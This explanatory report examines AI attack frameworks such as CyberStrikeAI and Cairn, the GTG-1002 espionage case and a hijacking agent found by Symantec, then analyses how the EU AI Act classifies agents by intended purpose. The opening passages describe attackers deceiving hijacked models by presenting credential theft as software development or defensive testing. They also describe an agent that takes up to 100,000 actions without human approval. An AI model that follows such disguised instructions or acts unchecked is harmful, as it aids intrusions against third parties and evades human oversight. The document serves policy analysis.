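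*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes another agent of this kind, which Symantec found in the summer of 2026. Its instructions covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing logins and installing software to mine cryptocurrency. It was designed to run on other people's AI services, which saved its operators money and protected them from account bans. Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy server that did not run the tools, so they are evidence of the agent's purpose but not of how well it worked.

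The operators of that agent stated a purpose only to the models they hijacked. They disguised the theft of logins as ordinary software development, much as GTG-1002 had claimed to be testing defences.

### What a stated purpose can do

CyberStrikeAI's clear warning to get permission was useful to honest users. A student or a new employee may not know that scanning a stranger's server can be illegal, and the warning can keep them from breaking the law by mistake.

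A tool's stated purpose can also matter in court. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, generally requires its members to outlaw supplying hacking programs for criminal use, but exempts work such as authorised testing. A developer can point to the stated purpose as evidence of intent, and a user who ignored a prominent warning will find it harder to claim ignorance. But a court can also consider the tool's features, its marketing and what the developer did after learning of attacks.

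GitHub's rules allow dual-use security tools but prohibit using the site to support an attack in progress. Under a rule like this, a tool's stated purpose helps a moderator distinguish CyberStrikeAI from a copy of exploit_agent, even though both can break into a website. But a stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could publish exploit_agent with CyberStrikeAI's warning copied to the top.

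None of this stops someone who has downloaded the code and is willing to break the law. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict what people may use software for, so limits like CyberStrikeAI's usually appear as warnings beside the code. A developer could use a licence that is not open source and make authorised use a condition, but this would change little for someone already committing a serious crime, who would then also be in breach of copyright.

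A technical check could be more effective. Like some commercial scanners, the software could refuse to attack a website until the user proves they control it by placing a code on it. This works if the developer runs the software on its own servers, but if the code is open source, an attacker can delete the check.

ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September, announced on 26 November that it had removed the open-source project from GitHub, citing attackers' growing use of CyberStrikeAI and similar tools. By then, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies (forks), and some remain online. ThreatBook advised users to question the safety of any copy they find. Careful companies will probably follow that advice, but criminals have less to lose by ignoring it, so the withdrawal may have reduced legitimate use more than misuse.

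ThreatBook now offers a closed edition to "verified enterprises only". This resembles the vetted access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to their cyber models, and it lets ThreatBook enforce the stated purpose as a condition of access. The change also replaces a free product with a paid one, so the company had a commercial reason for it as well as a safety one.

### Should developers publish these tools?

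Supporters of publication can argue that many organisations can't afford a team of human testers. Snorre's investigation found what appeared to be legitimate testers using Cairn. Open code also lets a company inspect a hacking tool before running it on its own network.

Supporters can also point to two earlier tools that security teams still use. Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks, has been popular with both testers and criminals for about two decades. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool whose maker screens its customers, but criminals got it through pirated copies.

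The weakness in this comparison is that older tools required more skill. A Metasploit user has to choose an attack and, if it fails, work out why and decide what to try next. An agent can do all of this for the user. The FBI says that ARTEX, another of the frameworks on CISA's list, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Italy's cyber response team reached a similar conclusion about agents in general, and Symantec's researchers said that combining familiar techniques in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

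These assessments come from people who have seen many attacks, but little public evidence shows a beginner succeeding. The busiest group in Snorre's study had automated feeding targets to Cairn, which takes some engineering ability. AI also doesn't always seem to make up for missing skill. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

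The evidence that these tools speed up attacks is stronger. Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. That speed gives defenders less time to respond, whatever the attacker's skill. However, Google says that these tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, which helps defenders.

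Another argument for publication is that attackers will build their own frameworks anyway. The makers of exploit_agent apparently built their own, GTG-1002 did so in 2025, and Google reports that a group linked to China is building one, probably for espionage. Withdrawing CyberStrikeAI would not have stopped any of them. But Klein of Anthropic called the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's system, and publication makes that part available to anyone. This most helps groups that could not have built a framework themselves, so the argument is good when applied to state-backed groups but much weaker when applied to small criminal ones.

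### Counting honest use against attacks

The dispute is harder to settle because nobody knows how many people use these frameworks legitimately and how many use them for attacks. CyberStrikeAI's 7,400 GitHub stars don't measure this, since criminals and security teachers can both star a project.

Snorre came closest to counting malicious and legitimate users by searching the internet for Cairn control panels that their operators had left open. More than 20 seemed malicious, and what Snorre calls a considerable number of others seemed to belong to legitimate testers. Without a figure for the second group, the ratio of malicious to legitimate use can't be calculated. The sample is also skewed because it includes only careless operators. Snorre saw no obvious state activity, and suggests that state hackers know how to secure their control panels.

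Counting users and counting uses could give opposite results. One criminal group in the study had 14 panels and over 1,100 attack projects. In a hypothetical case where 500 companies each tested themselves with Cairn twice a year, honest users would outnumber that group 500 to one, but its attack projects would outnumber their 1,000 tests. Neither count would measure how many flaws the companies repaired or how much damage the attackers did.

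ThreatBook's withdrawal offers a partial test of what attackers would have done without the published framework. If attacks with CyberStrikeAI fall and those with Cairn or PentAGI rise by the same amount, the attackers have only switched tools and the withdrawal has achieved little. If some attackers stop, especially less skilled ones, the case for withholding such tools becomes stronger.

The test would be hard to interpret because old copies still work and attacks are increasing for other reasons. Incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. Attacks with CyberStrikeAI could therefore keep rising even if the withdrawal had prevented some. Researchers would normally compare them with attacks using frameworks that are still available, but attackers who could no longer get CyberStrikeAI would switch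 to those same frameworks. Investigators could partly address this by recording, for each intrusion, which framework the attackers used, whether they had obtained it before or after the withdrawal, and how much they did by hand.

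## The EU AI Act's test of intended purpose

The warning on CyberStrikeAI's page was advice to its users. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, what a provider says its product is for can also determine the provider's legal duties. A provider is a person or organisation, based anywhere, that develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

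The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, regulates "high-risk" systems heavily, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works and complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent is usually an AI system that contains a general-purpose AI model, so two sets of rules can apply. Whether the system falls under the high-risk rules depends mainly on its intended purpose, while the strictest rules for models apply based on the model's capabilities.

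### How purpose makes a system high-risk

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the sales and promotional materials and statements, and the technical documentation. This wording follows the *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act with this year's amendments.

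Article 6 uses a system's intended purpose to decide whether it is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, or if its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

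The same software can be high-risk or not, depending on the purpose its provider sells it for. A program that marks written answers is not high-risk if its provider sells it for pub quizzes, but it is if the provider sells it for university entrance exams.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A system that profiles people never gets this exemption. A provider that uses the exemption must register the system and write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale.

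### Misuse that a provider should foresee

Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The term covers more than deliberate harm and includes, for example, an office manager innocently using note-taking software to compare job applicants. The definition also suits agents because it covers interaction with other AI systems, and agents often work with tools and agents from other companies.

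Foreseeable misuse matters mainly after a system has been classified as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse, then reduce those it can reasonably address through design or technical information. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, doesn't mention misuse. Article 9 therefore doesn't require providers of other systems to consider misuse, even when it is easy to predict.

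### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Paragraphs 10 to 14 deal with intended purpose.

Paragraph 10 repeats the two definitions and distinguishes purpose from misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and intended uses unambiguously, and cover every context if there are several.

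Paragraph 12 has the most important rules for general-purpose agents. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider also can't avoid this classification with one sentence in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the uses it excludes. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

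Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems and national authorities supervise them. Paragraph 14 is a reminder to customers and resellers that they can take on a provider's duties if they change a system or its purpose.

Under paragraph 12, whether a use counts as intended purpose or misuse depends on how clearly the provider has ruled it out. Suppose it is easy to foresee that customers will use a general office agent to rank job applicants. If the provider has ruled this out in all its materials, ranking applicants is misuse, and the agent can stay outside the high-risk class. If the provider has said nothing about it, ranking applicants becomes part of the agent's intended purpose.

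The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects national authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that classifies its system differently should keep a record of its reasons.

The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, although Slaughter and May, another law firm, found no formal timetable when the draft came out. No final version had appeared by early December, so the wording of paragraph 12 could still change.

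### Who decides what a general tool is for?

The law firm DLA Piper offers a different reading, in which the user determines the purpose of a general tool. A browser agent would then have no high-risk purpose until someone used it for something high-risk, and that person or company would be responsible for the consequences.

Article 25 of the Act gives this reading some support. It covers a customer who takes a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk and makes it high-risk by changing its purpose. The legislators must therefore have expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk class. But the Commission's draft also allows for such systems, because a provider can keep its product out of the class by limiting it properly.

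The definition of intended purpose favours the Commission when a provider advertises its agent for every kind of work, because sales materials count towards the purpose and such a broad claim includes hiring and lending. The Commission's case is weaker against a provider that publishes a general tool with a short technical description and no marketing. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, and treating a provider that names no use as having specified every use requires a further inference.

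The choice of reading also determines who has to do the compliance work. If the user sets the purpose, a ten-person recruitment firm could have to assess an agent whose model it cannot inspect. If the Commission is right, the developer of a browser agent must either prepare for uses in all eight areas or convincingly exclude them. Although the developer knows far more about the agent, the recruitment firm knows how the firm itself will treat applicants.

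### Several agents with one purpose

A provider might try to stay out of the high-risk class by dividing a job among several agents. One agent could collect CVs, a second summarise them, a third score the summaries and a fourth invite the top ten applicants to interviews. The provider could then describe all but the scoring agent as clerical tools.

Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend one of their principles to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An authority taking that approach would treat the four agents as one recruitment system. This closes a loophole like the one Jones and colleagues found in safety testing, where models that each passed alone caused harm when used together.

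The approach is easiest to apply when one company supplies all the agents and sells them for hiring. It is harder when a customer connects agents from four companies, none of which has mentioned hiring. Because the customer gave the combination its purpose, the customer seems the natural one to take on the provider's duties. The approach is hardest to apply when the agents connect to each other on their own while they work.

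### A meeting assistant goes through the test

Suppose a company sells an assistant that records meetings, writes summaries and sends out a list of tasks. The company later adds a browser to look up facts mentioned in the meeting and a tool for running code to analyse spreadsheets.

The assistant is clearly an AI system and isn't a safety component of anything, so its classification depends on Annex III. The company has to compare everything it has published about the product with the uses listed there. The table applies the draft guidelines to several versions. The results are probable readings, since no authority has decided such a case.

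| What the provider offers | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Notes and task lists, with no browser or code tool | Not high-risk |
| Browser and code tool added, sold as an assistant "for any office job", no limits | High-risk, because the purpose includes uses such as ranking applicants |
| Same product, with hiring excluded in the terms but an advertisement showing it ranking interviewees | High-risk, because the advertisement defeats the exclusion |
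| Same product, limited to meeting work in all materials, with high-risk uses excluded | Not high-risk |
| Same limited product, which a customer adapts to score job interviews | High-risk, with the customer as provider |
| Same limited product, which a thief uses to copy a client's files | Not high-risk |

The second and fourth versions have the same tools and capabilities and differ only in how the provider describes them. In the office assistant example, a tool for running code could undo most of the limits that a company had set. In this test, the same tool has no fixed effect on classification. It makes more uses feasible and foreseeable, which counts against a provider that has set no limits, but a provider with consistent materials can add it and stay outside the class.

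Paragraph 12 calls for consistent descriptions but does not require the provider to enforce them, so the assistant in the fourth row could still write a script that ranks applicants. A careful company would enforce its stated limits, for instance by having the assistant refuse to score people, which would also make those limits more believable to an authority.

Small changes in an assistant's function can affect how the Act treats it more than access to powerful tools does. A version that only transcribes job interviews might qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, but one that builds a profile of each applicant could not. A version that infers employees' emotions from their voices during meetings would probably be illegal, because Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

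The company also has some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Agents change often, so they may not keep this exemption for long, but nobody has yet said whether adding a new model or tool would count as a significant change.

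### When a customer changes the purpose

The customer in the fifth row falls under Article 25. Anyone who takes a system that is not high-risk and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

The original company then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it normally has to help the new provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), this help includes technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

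The original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its meeting assistant used for hiring, since it would otherwise have to support an adaptation it had forbidden. But the customer then has all the duties of a provider and no right to the documents needed to fulfil them. A law-abiding customer would have to choose another product, but one willing to ignore the restriction may also be willing to ignore those duties.

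Paragraph 12 of the draft limits how far a provider can exploit this relief. Suppose one line in a company's terms forbids adapting its system for high-risk uses, but its advertisements promote the system for hiring. Under the draft, the system was high-risk from the start, so a customer who uses it for hiring has not changed its purpose. The company remains the provider, with all its duties. It is less certain what counts as "clearly specified", and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

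Agents also depend on parts from other suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models and tools on what information and technical access they will give. Tools published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Many of the tools in Stein's census came from volunteers on GitHub. A company that builds a high-risk agent on such tools is responsible for the whole system, even though the volunteers don't have to give it any information or technical access.

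### Crimes are mostly not on the list

Annex III lists lawful but sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, where the danger is an unfair or mistaken decision about someone. Breaking into a company, defrauding a pensioner and designing a weapon are not listed uses, so they do not make an agent high-risk under the Act.

Anthropic offers Claude Code for writing software, a use that Annex III does not list. The hacking group GTG-1002 used it for espionage, which Anthropic had not intended, but Annex III does not list that use either, so Article 25 would not have made the hackers providers of a high-risk system. Some of their targets were chemical manufacturers, but the Annex III entry for critical infrastructure covers AI that serves as a safety component there, and an agent used to attack a plant is not a component of it.

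Treating the hackers as providers would have made little difference, because spies would have ignored the requirement for a conformity assessment, and criminal law already covers what they did. The more important gap is in the duties of the companies that supply agents. The provider of a recruitment agent has to consider how people might misuse it, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the provider of a far more capable coding agent has no such duty under these rules if it has kept its product out of the listed areas.

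The Commission can't fully close this gap by itself. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add a new use in employment or law enforcement, but a new area for hacking tools would need legislation.

Some crimes do fall under the Act's bans. Article 5 prohibits using AI to cause significant harm by distorting people's decisions through deception or by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Using an agent to talk elderly people into transferring their savings could break both rules. The Commission considers these bans particularly relevant to agents and warns that providers may need to build in safeguards to comply.

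### A ban that looks at safeguards

The 2026 amendments added a ban that treats misuse very differently from Article 6. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Under Article 5(1a), a provider can break this rule in two ways. It can offer a system intended for such material. It also breaks the rule, regardless of intent, if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and the system's design, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. The safeguards have to take foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

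A disclaimer is therefore no defence if the system readily produces the images. If the two image models that Jones and colleagues combined had produced a nude of a real person, the new test would apply mainly to the editing model's provider, because that model added the nudity.

The amending regulation lists possible safeguards, including filtered training data, refusals, limits on use and abuse detection. It also takes account of how a provider releases its system, because the makers of an open-source model can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

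Legislators could write a similar rule for hacking agents, but it would be harder to apply because authorised testers need working attack code, while few people have an honest need for intimate images of someone who has not agreed to them. Under the amending regulation, the provider of a system meant to make intimate images of consenting people has to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. The equivalent for a hacking agent would be proof that the target system's owner had agreed to the test, which CyberStrikeAI's open-source version left to its users.

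### The second track for the most capable models

The Act's other set of rules applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

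Intended purpose plays little part in the Act's rules for models with systemic risk. The Commission explains that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must also consider the models' autonomous abilities and use in agents when they manage risk.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
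| What triggers the duties | Intended purpose | Capability and reach |
| Who has most of the duties | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
| Main concern | Safety and rights in listed uses | Large-scale harm, including from misuse |
| When the rules apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

A Code of Practice explains how model providers can meet their duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory that has a model with systemic risk to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The first two cover much of the misuse that Annex III leaves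 out.

Under the Code, a provider writes a framework, like the one behind Anthropic's two cyber tiers, that sets out how it will assess and reduce these risks and who will be responsible. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission's study of the Code's eighth commitment, describes four responsibilities that providers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements matter for misuse because a company can restrict a model in response to a test result only if someone there has the authority to do so.

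Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

Capability-based duties suit dual-use models better because the provider can't avoid them with a narrow description. Anthropic, for example, would have duties concerning the risk that people use Claude for hacking, however its product page describes Claude Code. The amended Act also makes supervision somewhat more unified by giving the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The office can then examine both the model and the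 agent. When another company builds the agent, supervision is split between the AI Office, which covers the model, and a national authority, which covers the system.

### What neither track covers

The second track covers only the most capable models. Its strictest duties would probably not apply to the weaker open-weight models in the experiments that combined models, even though those weaker models did the harmful part of the work.

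It also covers models, not the agent software around them. CyberStrikeAI's open-source version probably fell outside most of the Act, because Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. ThreatBook's closed edition lost that exemption, but security testing is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

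Specialised biology tools can also fall outside both tracks. A model that only designs proteins is not general-purpose, and Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Providers of many tools in RAND's Red class may therefore have no duties under the Act, although the provider of a leading general-purpose model that operates those tools could. That provider may be the only company in the chain with a legal duty to consider biological misuse.

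### Criticism of the Act's approach to agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents because lawmakers designed it for conventional AI systems, before agents were in wide use. They say misuse by malicious actors is one of the problems it handles poorly. Much of their criticism concerns institutions, including how the Act divides monitoring and enforcement, how far it relies on companies to regulate themselves, and how many resources governments have provided.

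Events since the Act's adoption support the point about institutions. According to the amending regulation, the high-risk rules were postponed because standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026. Legislators also told the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff.

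The purpose test also relies heavily on self-regulation, because the provider describes its system's intended purpose and then uses that description to classify the system. An authority can check whether the manual matches the advertisement, and the draft guidelines give it good grounds to object if the two conflict. But even if they match, the authority could learn what customers do with an agent only from usage records or complaints.

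*AI Agents Under EU Law* starts from the agent's actions instead. It proposes that providers make a full inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They would then use the inventory to work out which laws apply, including privacy and cybersecurity laws as well as the AI Act.

For the meeting assistant, such an inventory would record that it sends emails to people outside the company, opens websites and runs code on customers' spreadsheets. It would show that the second and fourth versions in the table have identical powers, which isn't clear from their product descriptions. The provider could also see when a new tool had made the existing product description incomplete. But the entry for running code would be as open-ended as in any other list of an agent's capabilities, and the inventory couldn't show whether an email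 to a stranger is a sales offer or a fraud.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when assessed, plus the changes the provider planned for. An agent that picks up new tools, stores memories and changes its behaviour may no longer match what the assessors examined. The conclusion is persuasive for agents that can change freely, but a provider can reduce the problem by fixing the agent's set of tools and keeping good logs.

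### The case for intended purpose

Intended purpose has advantages as a legal test. A provider has to know its duties before it sells a product. It controls its own instructions and marketing, but it can't foresee every use customers will find. If the law classified agents only by what they could do, any agent with a browser and a code tool would be high-risk, because it could rank job applicants, mark exams or assess loans. Almost every general agent would then need a conformity assessment, including one that its owner uses to book hotels.

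The test also keeps duties proportionate to the use. Software that helps decide who gets a job should meet standards of data quality and human oversight that would be pointless for a program that tidies meeting notes. When legislators amended the definition of a safety component this year, they again tied it to the purpose the provider had determined, and said they wanted to avoid classifying more systems as high-risk than the risks justified.

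Holding a provider responsible for every conceivable use of a general tool would also raise a question of fairness, because it would punish the provider for other people's choices. A company that sells a word processor is not responsible for every blackmail letter typed on it. Small companies would find the cost of such liability hardest to bear.

These arguments are strongest for products with a settled use and weaker for a general-purpose agent, whose provider profits because customers can use it for almost anything. Paragraph 12 also reduces legal certainty by making classification depend on an overall impression of a company's materials, since two authorities could interpret the same website differently.

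A law can take misuse into account without making providers liable for every conceivable use. The ban on intimate images covers only results that are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and it requires only safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system. The high-risk rules similarly limit a provider's risk management to risks it can reasonably reduce. A law could keep intended purpose as the test for hiring or lending software, and separately require providers of powerful agents to take reasonable precautions against a few serious and predictable crimes. The Act already comes close to this for companies that make the most capable models, but not for those that build agents on them.
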